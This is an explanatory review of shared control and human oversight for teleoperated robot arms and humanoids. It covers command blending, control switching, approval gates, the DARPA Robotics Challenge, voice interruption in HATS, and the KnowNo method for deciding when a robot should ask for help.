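A drawback of the simplification is that the software never makes a movement just to find out what the operator wants, because the calculation assumes that the uncertainty will clear up without any effort.

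### Faster, but not always preferred

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with ordinary blending in a user study. The method let people finish tasks faster and with less joystick input, but their ratings of the two systems were divided. Some disliked giving up control, even though it saved them time.

Earlier studies also differed on how much help people want. According to Dragan and Srinivasa, You and Hauser found that people preferred full autonomy for a complicated movement in simulation, where they only had to click on the goal. Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control for tasks such as grasping an object.

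Dragan and Srinivasa suggest task difficulty as an explanation. They had eight people teleoperate a robot arm through a system that tracked their body movements, and they varied the difficulty of the grasp, the strength of the assistance and whether the software's prediction was right. People preferred aggressive help on the hard tasks and were split on the easy ones. This fits the earlier results, since autonomy saved a lot of time in You and Hauser's task but little in Kim's. However, eight people are too few to settle the question, and difficulty doesn't obviously explain the mixed ratings for hindsight optimisation, where the extra help did save time.

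A warehouse might reasonably choose the faster system anyway. The choice is harder for someone who uses a robot arm to eat or drink at home, because she may also want to do these things herself. An evaluation that measures only speed would not capture that preference.

### Who may switch control

A robot can also switch between the operator's commands and the software's instead of mixing them, so that only one of the two controls it at any moment. In a *human-initiative* system only the operator can decide when to switch, in a *robot-initiative* system only the software can, and in a *mixed-initiative* system either can.

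Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested all three on a small wheeled robot. Their switching software runs a route planner in the background to calculate how fast the robot should be approaching its destination, and subtracts the robot's actual speed. It smooths this error over time so that a brief pause does not count for much:

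*new average = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × old average*

When the average error reaches about 0.07 metres a second, control passes from whoever is driving, the operator or the AI, to the other. A robot standing still has an error of 0.1 metres a second, so the average takes about 20 updates to rise from zero to 0.07. These numbers come from replaying an earlier experiment to find the settings that best matched when people had switched. Another rule prevents switching while the robot is reversing, since the driver is then probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

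In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a course and back. In one part of the course, noise in the laser scanner made the autonomous driving worse. In another, the operators had to judge whether pairs of rotated shapes matched, which took their attention off the driving. In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search one floor of a university building for hazard signs and "victims" (a toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one). A box partly blocked one doorway, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

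| Who could switch | Mean time, simulated robot | Mean time, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (teleoperation throughout) | – | 366.3 s |
| Operator only | 418.5 s | 327.9 s |
| Software only | 392.3 s | – |
| Either | 374.2 s | 349.5 s |

Mixed initiative looks best in the simulation, and people rated it less demanding than doing all the switching themselves. But the times for operator-only switching came from an experiment with the same people seven months earlier, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run.

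The second experiment avoided this problem by varying the order of the conditions, and the advantage disappeared. Operators who could switch for themselves were clearly faster than those who had to teleoperate throughout. The mixed-initiative times did not differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues blame what they call a *conflict for control*. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or edged through the blocked doorway. The software detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back. There were 15.1 switches per run, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, but this could be because slower drivers triggered more switches. Several participants said they generally trusted the software but found it intrusive at times, and some thought it unnecessary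 because they could easily switch modes themselves.

For a robot with one attentive operator, these results favour letting the operator decide when to switch. The software's ability to take over would be more useful if she were busy or lost her connection. The simulation partly covered a busy operator, but neither experiment tested a lost connection.

### Language models that choose what the joystick does

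Many people who need a robot arm because of a disability control it with a simple device, such as a joystick they move with their tongue. A two-way joystick cannot control an arm's position, rotation and gripper all at once, so users keep switching modes. In one mode, pushing the stick up might raise the arm, and in another it might open the gripper.

*LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to choose the mode. When the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, the software describes in words where the gripper is relative to the objects, and the model predicts the most useful action for each direction of the joystick. If the user has just performed the most likely action, the software switches to the second most likely one, provided its probability is above 0.2. A screen shows the current settings, and the user can change any of them by pressing a button. A second language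 model turns these corrections into written rules for next time, such as one about rolling the gripper to pour from a bottle.

Ten people used the system to pour from a bottle and to put a book on a shelf, three times each. The average number of manual switches fell from 7.5 to 3.9 for pouring and from 6.3 to 3.3 for the book. By the third attempt, a version that could not learn from corrections needed significantly more switches on both tasks, so the improvement did not come only from people getting used to the arm.

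Tao and colleagues did not analyse completion times, so the study does not establish that LAMS saves time. The participants were aged 21 to 25 and used an ordinary game controller, so the results may not apply to people using tongue or head controls. The model also had trouble with rotation: it set the joystick correctly 80% of the time when users needed to tilt the gripper up or down, but only 40% of the time for turning left or right and 50% for rolling.

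LAMS differs from blending in that the user still makes every movement. If the model guesses wrong, she can quickly correct it by pressing a button, but if she doesn't notice, an upward push might open the gripper while it is holding the bottle.

### Inferring a whole task from video

A joystick movement may show which apple an operator is reaching for, but not whether she means to put it on a plate or in a basket. The robot needs that information to finish the job. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called VIM to infer both the current action ("pick up the apple") and what they call the mission ("put the apple on the plate").

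VIM is a version of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that handles images and text, trained further on 5,500 recordings from 11 groups of robot data, with another 1,100 kept for validation and testing. During teleoperation, VIM receives a list of the actions already completed and four pairs of images from the robot's front and wrist cameras, taken since the operator last took control. It then describes the action and the mission in ordinary language, whereas earlier systems such as CASPER chose from a fixed list of skills and objects. If the operator confirms the description, it becomes the instruction for a vision-language-action model, which takes over the arm.

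Jia and colleagues first compared VIM's descriptions with the correct labels, using a similarity score that gives identical sentences a 1. VIM scored 0.82 for missions, while the best of the untrained models scored 0.56. For tasks whose labels had not appeared in its training, VIM's score fell to 0.72. Part of VIM's lead may come from having learned the labels' wording, because another model could give a correct description and still lose points for phrasing it differently.

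VIM scored 0.78 when given only the first moment of an action, and just 0.85 near the end. So the scene and the list of completed actions seem to provide most of the information, and the operator's movement adds fairly little. In terms of Bayes' rule, VIM has a strong prior, which works well when an egg is next to an egg tray but could mislead the robot when the operator wants to do something unusual, such as take a cracked egg to the bin.

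The researchers then tested VIM on a real arm that an operator controlled with a motion-tracking glove, using five tasks with five trials of each. On average, the operator spent 34.6% less time teleoperating with VIM than with GPT-4o in its place, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. VIM took 0.70 to 0.81 seconds on average to make a prediction, depending on the task, compared with about 1.9 to 2.3 seconds for Luna and 3.1 to 3.5 for GPT-4o. A gripper moving at 10 cm a second travels 7 or 8 cm before VIM makes a prediction. It travels 19 to 35 cm before the GPT models do, and may have finished the movement by then.

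These percentages compare VIM with two general models that were not trained for the job. Neither model produced a usable prediction for sweeping up trash, so the operator had to control the whole task manually, which increased VIM's advantage. Jia and colleagues also used a different version of GPT-5.6, called Sol, to help label their training data, but did not include it in the comparison. The vision-language-action model had at least 100 demonstrations of each task, so the experiment did not test whether the arm could finish a task it had never learned.

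Less teleoperation does not necessarily make the job faster either, because the vision-language-action model moved more slowly than a skilled operator. The model could still be useful if the operator can do something else while it works, rather than having to watch it the whole time.

### When the guess is wrong

The obvious objection to shared control is that when the software predicts the wrong goal, its commands oppose the operator's. Suppose the operator pushes left at 10 cm a second while the software, having predicted that she wants the carton on the right, commands 10 cm a second to the right. If *a*, the weight on the software's command, is 0.3, the arm moves left at 4 cm a second. At 0.5 it stands still, and at 0.8 it moves right at 6 cm a second.

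Dragan and Srinivasa prove that blending cannot stop the operator from moving the arm, except in contrived cases where the software exactly cancels every command she could give, or takes full control and holds the arm still. This guarantee is weak because it does not ensure that she can move the arm to the left carton.

Designers could keep *a* below 0.5. If the two commands are equally fast, the arm would then move in the operator's direction whenever they conflict. But this also limits the help when the prediction is right, so a drift of 4 cm a second would never fall below 2 cm a second.

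A better remedy is to treat her resistance as evidence of which carton she wants. If the right-hand carton has a probability of 0.8 and she pushes left, the likelihoods from the earlier example lower that probability to 0.5, and a second push lowers it to 0.2. Software that updates its prediction several times a second should therefore stop steering against her quite quickly.

This only works if her real goal is one of those listed in the software. Suppose she wants to move a loose strap lying near the left carton. Her movement might have a likelihood of 0.02 if her goal were the left carton and 0.005 if it were the right one. The movement fits both goals poorly, but Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other, so the left carton still gets a probability of 0.8. A similar problem arose in Chiou and colleagues' building, where the software measured progress towards a destination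 and could not represent a detour to read a sign.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by also checking whether any known goal explains the operator's input well. If none does, the robot gives back full control. It can then record how she does the task and add the new goal to its list. In tests, this worked about as well as it should when the goal was already on the list, and better than earlier shared-control methods when it wasn't. VIM avoids the conflict by having the operator confirm the mission before the arm acts on it, but this interrupts her and relies on her reading the description properly.

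When the software checks how well an operator's movements fit the known goals, it may find no match because she wants something new or because she is steering badly, perhaps due to a tremor or delayed video. If it can't tell these cases apart, it may withdraw its help from the people who need it most.

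## Approving actions that an AI proposes

At an approval gate, the operator only accepts or refuses what the software proposes, whereas under shared control she keeps her hand on the controller even when the software does most of the steering. Approving takes much less effort per carton, but she can judge only what the screen shows, and the scene may have changed since the cameras recorded it.

### One approval, step by step

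The carton arm first photographs the trailer, and its software outlines each carton and checks for damage. If the software misses the tear, or draws the outline 3 cm too far left, every later step relies on that mistake. The operator may miss the mistake too, because the software draws its proposed grasp on the same wrong outline, so the two match on her screen.

The agent then drafts a plan, such as "Pick up the torn carton from the side. Place it on the side table." Ordinary code can check the form of the plan, for example that every step includes a position and a skill the arm has, but this check won't detect that the side table is already full.

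Next, a motion planner checks reach and collision. It looks for joint angles that would put the gripper at each point on the path and tests whether the arm or the carton would overlap anything in its model of the trailer. But the model may be incomplete, so a path still passes the check if a torn flap will swing down once the carton leaves the stack, or if someone is standing where the cameras can't see.

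The software now shows the proposal and waits for the operator's answer. A still picture with a marked grasp shows where the gripper will end up, while an animation also shows the path but takes longer to watch. Meanwhile, the camera image behind the proposal gets older. *HATS* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports times for similar steps on a system with four robot arms: 0.8 seconds to find a grasp, 4.5 to find where an object should go, and 3.6 to plan. If the carton arm ran these steps one after another, its camera image would be 8.9 seconds old when the proposal appeared. If the operator then took six seconds to answer, the arm would start moving on information about 15 seconds old.

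By the time a robot acts on an operator's approval, a leaning carton may have slid down, so that the side she approved for the grasp is wedged against its neighbour. She can also approve a proposal she hasn't seen if she clicks "yes" just as the software replaces one proposal with another. Designers can prevent this by numbering the proposals and having the software accept only an answer whose number matches the current proposal.

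Once the arm is moving, the suction cup may slip, or the contents may shift and tip the carton. The operator can stop the arm, but she needs to know what it is about to do to judge whether she should. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of 16 search-and-rescue missions, found that operators were valuable when robots got stuck or met a major obstacle. But the robots communicated little about their errors and intentions, so operators may have stepped in when the robots would have done just as well alone.

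Finally, the arm reports the result. It should report "Placed on the side table" only after a camera has confirmed that the carton is there, not merely after the arm has finished moving. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, the researchers removed an object needed for a fixed sequence of steps, and the arm still made the movements to place it.

### How much one approval covers

In this example the operator approves a plan for one carton, but designers could ask her to approve a larger or smaller piece of work. The table below assumes 200 cartons and five seconds per decision. Following Lin and colleagues, it divides picking into four movements (approach, descend, close the gripper, lift) and placing into three (descend, release, retreat).

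| What the operator approves | Example | Decisions | Total time | What she can't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Empty the trailer and keep damaged goods off the belt" | 1 | 5 s | Which cartons the software treats as damaged |
| A plan for one carton | "Pick it up from the side, then place it on the side table" | 200 | 17 min | The exact grasp and the path |
| A single skill | "Pick it up from the side", with the grasp marked | 400 | 33 min | The path to the grasp |
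| A trajectory for one movement | An animation of the gripper's descent | 1,400 | 1 h 57 min | Objects missing from the software's model |

Approving every movement would take nearly two hours for one trailer, and so many similar requests would encourage automation bias. Approving only the goal takes almost no time, but the operator is never told about a torn carton. A sensible compromise is to approve the goal once and then approve each skill the robot uses on a damaged carton. With ten damaged cartons, the operator would make 21 decisions in less than two minutes, although the software has to recognise which cartons need her attention.

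The wording of an approval request matters as much as the number of requests. Whatever sentence the operator approves, the robot's policy still decides how to move, and a request as vague as "move the carton" would even allow the robot to lift the carton by its torn panel.

A trained policy may not have a complete trajectory to show the operator. The policies that Lin and colleagues trained predicted 16 to 32 steps ahead and carried out 8 to 16 of them before predicting again. At an assumed 20 steps a second, the longest prediction would cover 1.6 seconds, which is probably less than a full pick takes. The software could preview the rest in simulation, but the policy might move differently once the real carton shifted. It would be more practical for the operator to approve the sentence describing the action, along with limits such as a marked area that the gripper may not touch and a maximum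 grip force. Conventional software can then enforce those limits whatever path the policy takes.

### Editing, choosing and vetoing

An operator who can only answer yes or no can't tell the software what is wrong with a proposal. Suppose the proposed grasp is good but 5 cm too close to the tear. If she refuses it, the software has to start again with no information about what was wrong. If she can drag the grasp to a better spot, she fixes the problem in a couple of seconds. However, the arm may not be able to reach the new spot, or its elbow may hit the trailer wall on the way, so the software has to repeat its checks before the arm moves.

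The software could also offer three grasps and let her choose. This helps when the software can find good grasps but ranks them badly. Choosing among three takes her longer than judging one proposal. If the software has missed the tear, all three grasps may pull on it, so the list needs a "none of these" button.

With a timed veto, the robot arm acts unless the operator objects within a set time, so it doesn't have to wait when she is busy. But it may also carry out bad proposals she hasn't seen. If she is busy or away for 20 of 200 proposals, and 5% of all proposals are bad, on average one bad proposal will go ahead unreviewed. With an approval gate, the arm would have waited for her 20 times instead. Avoiding those waits may justify the risk of a burst carton, but not of a crushed hand. A lost connection is more serious, because she can't veto anything until it returns, so the arm should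 treat it as a refusal.

### Approval at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Robot operators were approving machine-made plans well before language models could write them. At the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition, each team had an hour to get its robot through eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Organisers interrupted the data link, but a separate, very slow link stayed up throughout, so operators could exchange small messages with the robot during a blackout.

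*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that the teams divided the work between operators and software in similar ways. Operators usually pointed out an object in the camera picture, and in many teams the software then worked out its exact position. The software also planned the robot's footsteps, which operators could adjust. Atkeson and colleagues write that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. But *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), from the research institute IHMC, whose team came second, describes the IHMC robot's work in that period as direct teleoperation. Whether a team calls its robot teleoperated evidently depends on how much planning software it takes for granted.

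*Director*, by Marion, Fallon and colleagues, describes the interface that MIT's team built for its Atlas humanoid robot. When the robot had to pick up a drill, for example, the software fitted a 3D model of the drill to a laser scan for the operator to approve. It then planned a reach, which she also had to approve before the robot moved its arm and closed its hand. Approving the fit separately made sense because, if the model was in the wrong place, a reach towards it would still look correct on the screen.

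The operator's main screen listed the steps of the task and showed the current request, such as "Please approve the footstep plan", with buttons to accept or reject it. She could correct an object's position before accepting it, and the software would plan from the corrected position. For the valve, she clicked two points around it in a camera picture, and the software searched that region for the exact fit. If she rejected a proposal, the sequence paused. She could then use a second screen to set positions for the robot's hands and feet, and return to the automatic sequence once the problem was fixed.

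MIT's operators also had to look for possible collisions, a check that software normally does. Planning a path that avoided collisions took 10 to 60 seconds and sometimes produced awkward movements, so the team removed the software's collision checks. The operators couldn't preview a plan in simulation either, because the simulator ran at less than a tenth of real speed.

Over the two days, the robot carried out 79 automatically generated plans and 29 teleoperated ones, not counting the driving, which an operator controlled directly. Problems interrupted the automatic sequence four times, and people rather than the software noticed all four. This reflects less badly on the software than it would otherwise, because the team had deliberately turned the steps most likely to fail into questions for the operator.

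On the first day the robot fell while getting out of the car. The team's sequence had left out the step of switching off the controller that worked the throttle with the robot's ankle. The operator's job during the exit was to approve the generated plans, and a plan can look fine even when a step is missing. The operators noticed that the ankle was in the wrong position and tried to correct it, but the robot lost its balance as it stood up. The team had never practised driving and getting out in one go because its laboratory was too small. The team added the missing step overnight, and the exit worked on the second day.

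The fall broke an actuator in the robot's right arm and damaged sensors, so an operator had to do much of the door opening by teleoperation. Opening the door took 228 seconds longer than on the second day. The robot still walked through the doorway automatically, and the times for that part differed by only one second between the two days.

The robot fell again on the second day, after using the drill. As its pelvis turned through 180 degrees, the software changed the angle to −180 and the controller became unstable. The operator could hardly have caught this by looking at the plan, because the fault was in the software that carried it out. Operators also still had to watch the robot after approving a plan. On the rough terrain, one saw a foot clip a block and triggered a recovery step, which steadied the robot.

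Marion and colleagues later measured how much the automation helped. One operator used each of four versions of the interface ten times to have the robot walk up to a valve and turn it. The versions ranged from teleoperation to the full sequence of automatic steps. Automation shortened the task, and completion times were more predictable with the full sequence than with teleoperation. Because only one operator took part, the test can't show how much a newcomer would gain.

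### Operator error at the finals

Atkeson and colleagues collected reports from the teams on what went wrong. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Teams may not explain their own failures accurately, and Atkeson and colleagues had competed on the joint WPI-CMU team. But teams have little reason to invent mistakes by their own operators, so the finding is fairly believable.

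Time pressure seems to have been part of the problem. The WPI-CMU team decided not to hurry. Its robot finished the first run only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit and did not fall on either day. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe the team's controller, which detected likely failures, stopped the robot and let a person intervene. During the drill task, the controller froze the robot when it was close to pushing itself over, and the operator then brought it back into balance.

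*NimbRo Rescue* (2018), another team's account, describes the opposite case, in which an operator triggered the wrong motion and nothing in the interface protected the robot from a dangerous command. The team proposed designing the interface to prevent likely mistakes and having the robot pause by itself when it detected an unexpected situation. These cases suggest that software should check the operator's commands, even when an operator already checks the machine's proposals.

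Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, compared the teams' methods with their task times and critical incidents. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the work between operator and robot, and if they combined data from several sensors into views the operator could change. Boston Engineering (2022) reports the evaluation team's advice to simulate a movement before carrying it out, and to use fewer operators or give each a distinct function. The evaluators also found that success depended heavily on training.

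The advice on interfaces conflicts. Operators wanted to control their robots at five levels, from individual joints up to whole tasks, and to switch between them quickly. But Atkeson and colleagues suggest that the best interface may be "a large green go button and a much larger red STOP button." MIT's design is a reasonable compromise, with simple questions on one screen and full manual control on another. Its weakness was that only someone with training could rescue the robot when the sequence failed, although anybody on the team could answer the questions.

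Robots have since become much faster, so each approval adds proportionally more time to a task. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* reports that IHMC's current humanoid goes through doors automatically in tens of seconds with little attention from its operator. MIT's robot needed nine plans for its door on the second day. If a modern robot took 30 seconds to get through a door, and its operator spent five seconds approving each of nine plans, the approvals would take 45 seconds, longer than the task itself.

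### Confirming a target compared with using a joystick

For repetitive work, approving a target can be much faster than teleoperation. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 people in virtual-reality headsets used a simulated rover arm to pick up Moon rocks and put them on a platform. In half of the trials, participants controlled the arm with a joystick. In the other half, they looked at a rock, the software highlighted it, and they pressed a button to confirm. Without the button, the arm might have reached for every rock they glanced at. Once they confirmed, the arm grasped and lifted the rock by itself, and they chose where to put it by looking at a spot and pressing the button again.

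In this design, the person picks each rock and then approves the software's interpretation of her choice. She does not review the arm's path in advance.

| Average result | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rock | 47.7 s | 18.4 s |
| Time to grasp | 27.8 s | 6.6 s |
| Time to place | 19.9 s | 11.8 s |
| Self-reported workload, out of 100 | 32.5 | 18.3 |
| Error in precise placement | 2.4 cm | 4.1 cm |
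| Successful precise placements | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

In some trials, participants also had to respond to spoken alerts, such as "oxygen low", every 8 to 15 seconds. When they could put the rock anywhere on the platform, telling two kinds of alert apart slowed them by 20.2% with the joystick and 7.1% with gaze. When placement had to be precise, the slowdowns were only 2.7% and 1.2%, respectively. He and colleagues found no difference in how quickly or accurately people answered the alerts.

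The joystick allowed more precise placement because people could keep correcting the rock's position until they let go of it. The target was a square 10 cm wide, and the rocks were 5 to 10 cm across. With gaze control, the software aimed for the point on the platform where the person was looking. A one-degree error in measuring the person's gaze moves that point by about 1.7 cm at a distance of one metre, and the arm's controller accepted any position within 1 cm of its target. He and colleagues suggest letting the operator take over for the final adjustment. It would be simpler to let the operator move the marked spot slightly before confirming it.

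The errors may not matter much if the operator can try again. He and colleagues' figures imply that precise placement took about 52 seconds per rock with the joystick and 19 with gaze. Even if the operator had to redo every failed placement by joystick, and always succeeded the second time, gaze would still be faster, averaging about 26 seconds compared with 55 for the joystick. But if a dropped sample breaks, gaze's 18 failures, compared with 9 for the joystick, are a serious drawback.

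The experiment also made approval look easier than it would be on the Moon. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every rock, so the first step of the approval cycle could not fail. Timing differed slightly between the two methods. With the joystick, the clock started when the participant first moved the arm, but with gaze it started only after the arm had reached its waiting position.

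### Letting the operator interrupt

In Lin and colleagues' human–agent teleoperation system (HATS), an AI agent acts without asking for approval. The operator controls two robot arms by moving a matching pair of smaller ones, while the agent controls two assisting arms. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plans the assisting arms' work from ready-made skills such as "pick", "place" and "pour". Because the operator's hands are busy, she supervises the agent by voice, with commands such as "pause", "stop", and "retry" if an arm misses its grasp.

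Lin and colleagues tested the system on seven tasks, including packing a box and lifting a small table, with 20 trials of each. The operator and agent together succeeded in 86.4% of trials, compared with 90.0% for two expert operators who controlled two arms each. The agent alone succeeded in 35.0%, and a single operator who switched between pairs of arms succeeded in 50.7%.

The single operator's figure is low because three of the tasks were impossible for her and counted as zero successes. In the other four, she succeeded in 71 of 80 trials alone and 73 with HATS. On those tasks the agent mostly made her faster, reducing her average time from 15.3 seconds to 11.3. Thirteen novices with ten minutes of training did about as well as the experts had, at 86.6% with HATS and 89.4% in pairs. They also found HATS less physically demanding and less rushed than switching between arms.

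The voice commands worked in 90% of staged collision tests, and the only failure came from a speech-recognition error. Without supervision, every test failed. But speech recognition took 1.5 seconds, during which an arm moving at 10 cm a second travels 15 cm, so an operator who waits until a collision is obvious may be too late.

Approving the agent's written plans would probably not have prevented most of the failures. Lin and colleagues analysed 20 failures and traced 13 to the arms' built-in control software, which sometimes failed to find workable joint angles for a command that had succeeded before. Four came from inaccurate grasps and three from the human operator. A person reviewing a plan such as "pick up the cup with the left arm" would have had no reason to reject it. For tabletop tasks that people can easily repeat, being able to interrupt the robot may be enough. Approval is more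 useful when the plan itself is likely to be wrong and a person can't undo the result.

The HATS and lunar results are hard to combine because the studies used different tasks and gave the software different amounts of help. A new test would be needed to show whether the time saved on Moon rocks would also be saved on cartons. This problem is common in research on robots with language models, which Wang and colleagues found is still largely exploratory and uses a wide range of set-ups and measures.

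### Safeguards that don't depend on the approval

The most basic protections, the safety layer's limits on speed and force, have to work whether the operator approved a goal or a single movement. For example, HATS limits the force of its grippers, and in the lunar study the joints had the same speed limits in both arrangements.

A safe speed depends on how quickly the arm can stop. Ignoring the distance it needs to brake,

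*highest safe speed = clearance ÷ delay before the arm stops*

With 5 cm of clearance, the robot's speed limit is 3.3 cm a second if a stop command takes 1.5 seconds, and 50 cm a second if a wired button acts within 0.1 seconds. The wired button also works when the network or the speech recognition fails, which is why HATS has a physical emergency stop.

Designers must also decide what "stop" makes the robot do. In HATS, the spoken command halts the assisting arms, cancels the remaining steps and then returns the arms to their starting positions. This return movement is convenient when the table is clear, but it would be dangerous if someone's hand were in the way. An emergency stop should not start another movement, and the arm should keep holding whatever it is carrying if letting go would cause harm.

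The last safeguard is a fresh check just before the arm moves. The carton arm could take a new picture and confirm that the torn carton is still within, say, 1 cm of its approved position, that nothing new is in the path, and that the approval is recent. If any check fails, the arm should not move. HATS similarly compares the scene with its stored plan before each run. When the researchers added an object to a scene planned for two objects, or took one away, the software detected the mismatch and made a new plan.

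Whether an approval still counts after the plan changes depends on what the operator approved. If she approved the goal of putting the torn carton on the side table, that approval still holds after the carton slides 4 cm, because the goal is the same. If she approved a particular trajectory, the arm needs approval for the new one.

A robot can also keep carrying out an approved plan after it loses contact with its operator. At the DARPA finals, MIT's robot lost its network link while walking, finished its plan and then stood still. This worked because nothing in its path had changed. The team was confident about plans of 8 to 10 steps on uneven ground, but with people walking nearby, even a few steps could be too many without a new check.

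## When a robot should ask for help

A robot that asks only about doubtful actions takes up much less of the operator's time than one that needs approval for every action. But its designers have to decide how doubtful an action must be to justify interrupting her, and how the software can measure doubt.

### What a question is worth

Let *p* be the chance that the carton arm picks a wrong action if it decides alone, and *L* the loss from a wrong action. Acting alone then costs *pL* on average. Asking costs *c*, which covers the operator's time and the arm's wait. It doesn't remove all the risk either, because she may misread the picture or press the wrong button. If *e* is the chance of a wrong action after asking, asking costs *c + eL* on average. The arm should ask when that is less than *pL*, which means when

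*L(p − e) > c*

Suppose a question takes five seconds and cleaning up a burst carton takes about 17 minutes, roughly 200 times as long. Then *c* is 1 and *L* is 200. If 2% of actions still go wrong after the operator answers, the arm should ask whenever *p* is above 0.02 + 1/200, or 0.025.

Most of that threshold comes from the operator's mistakes, and the rest comes from the value of her time. If she made no mistakes, the threshold would fall to 0.005, and the arm would ask even about cartons it handles correctly 99 times in 100. If poor video raised her error rate to 10%, the threshold would be 0.105. Asking about a carton that the arm has an 8% chance of mishandling would then do harm even if her time were free, because she would be more likely than the arm to make a mistake.

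The threshold also depends on how serious the mistake would be. If the worst outcome is that an undamaged carton goes to the side table, *L* might be only 10, and the arm should act alone when *p* is at most 0.12. The penalty for asking also rises when the operator is busy with another robot, a familiar problem for the remote staff who answer confirmation requests from driverless cars.

The chance of error, *p*, is the hardest number to get. A company can estimate *L* and *c* from its records, but nobody can observe *p* for the carton in front of the arm. A language model gives a probability for each possible answer, but answers with a probability of 0.9 may be right only 70% of the time. Designers therefore have to check the model's probabilities against cases with known answers.

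### How KnowNo decides

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a method called KnowNo around such a comparison. In one of their examples, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

KnowNo describes the scene and the instruction in text, and a language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, "an option not listed here". It then gives the model the list as a multiple-choice question and uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as that option's score. If it scored whole sentences instead, longer ones would get lower scores just for their length, and two wordings of the same action would split its probability between them.

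The software then needs a cut-off for the scores. KnowNo gets it from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns scores of unknown quality into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. Designers collect a number of calibration cases and label the right option in each. For every case they calculate 1 minus the score of the right option, which is large when the model gave the right answer little probability. They sort these numbers, called *nonconformity scores*, from smallest to largest. With *N* cases and an error target of *ε*, they take the one at

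*rank = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up*

For 400 cases and an error target of 15%, the calculation is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the method uses the 341st smallest number. If that number is 0.82, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

If a new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its nonconformity score is equally likely to land in any of 401 places in the sorted list. It has a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of landing in one of the lowest 341, in which case the right option survives the cut-off. This holds however bad the model's scores are.

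If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the operator for help. Suppose the model gives "side table" 0.58 and "belt" 0.27 for one carton, and every other option less than 0.1. Two options remain, so the arm asks the operator to choose between them. If the next carton gets 0.86 for "side table" and 0.06 for "belt", only "side table" remains, and the arm moves the carton there without asking.

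The operator picks the right option if it is on the shortened list and stops the robot if it isn't. So the 15% of cases that may fail include some harmless stops. The rest are more worrying, because the list was cut to a single wrong option and the robot carried it out without asking.

In a five-step job, a cut-off that kept the right option 85% of the time at each step would keep it at all five steps only 44% of the time, if the steps were independent. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences. They represent each sequence by the lowest score among its right actions, so the cut-off keeps the right option at every step in at least 85% of sequences.

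KnowNo uses neither *L* nor *c*. Its designers choose how often the robot may fail, and the same 15% limit applies whether the mistake is putting a metal bowl in the microwave or a sponge in the wrong drawer. Other methods, such as ThriftyDAgger, which trains robots on people's corrections, start from a chosen number of interruptions instead. Either choice implicitly sets how bad a mistake is compared with a question.

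### What KnowNo achieved, and what came after

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about the object, the number ("a few blocks") or the position. Across 200 trials for each kind of vagueness, KnowNo came closest overall to the target of 85% success. The main alternative, Simple Set, assumes the model's scores are accurate and adds up the highest ones until they reach the target. In the vaguest tasks, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set for the same success. A much cruder method, which asked the model to state whether it was certain, also did well at some levels of success, but designers could not adjust it.

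The researchers then used two real robots. One sorted toy food to suit a person after being told only some of their tastes, and the other tidied an office kitchen. To make the comparison fair, they set Simple Set's target so that its plans would be right about as often as KnowNo's.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
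| Food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food, never asks | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | None |

In the kitchen, asking for help raised the number of completed tasks from 51 to 76 in every 100. The robot asked 67 questions per 100 tasks, or 2.7 for each extra success. By the asking rule, this is worthwhile if a failed task is worse than having to answer 2.7 questions, as most failures would be. The help was not very selective, though, since the food-sorting robot asked at least once in 92% of its trials. The researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen would presumably ask fewer questions.

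KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of action, so it doesn't protect against failures in carrying out that action, such as the gripper dropping a bowl. In 11 of 100 kitchen tasks, the robot failed even though the plan was right.

Ren and colleagues also tried the kitchen plans with GPT-3.5, an older language model that tended to favour the letters D and E regardless of which options they labelled. Its plans were still right 87% of the time, but it asked for help with 86% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the success rate but doesn't limit demands on the operator's time, so even a worthless model could reach the target by asking for help with every task.

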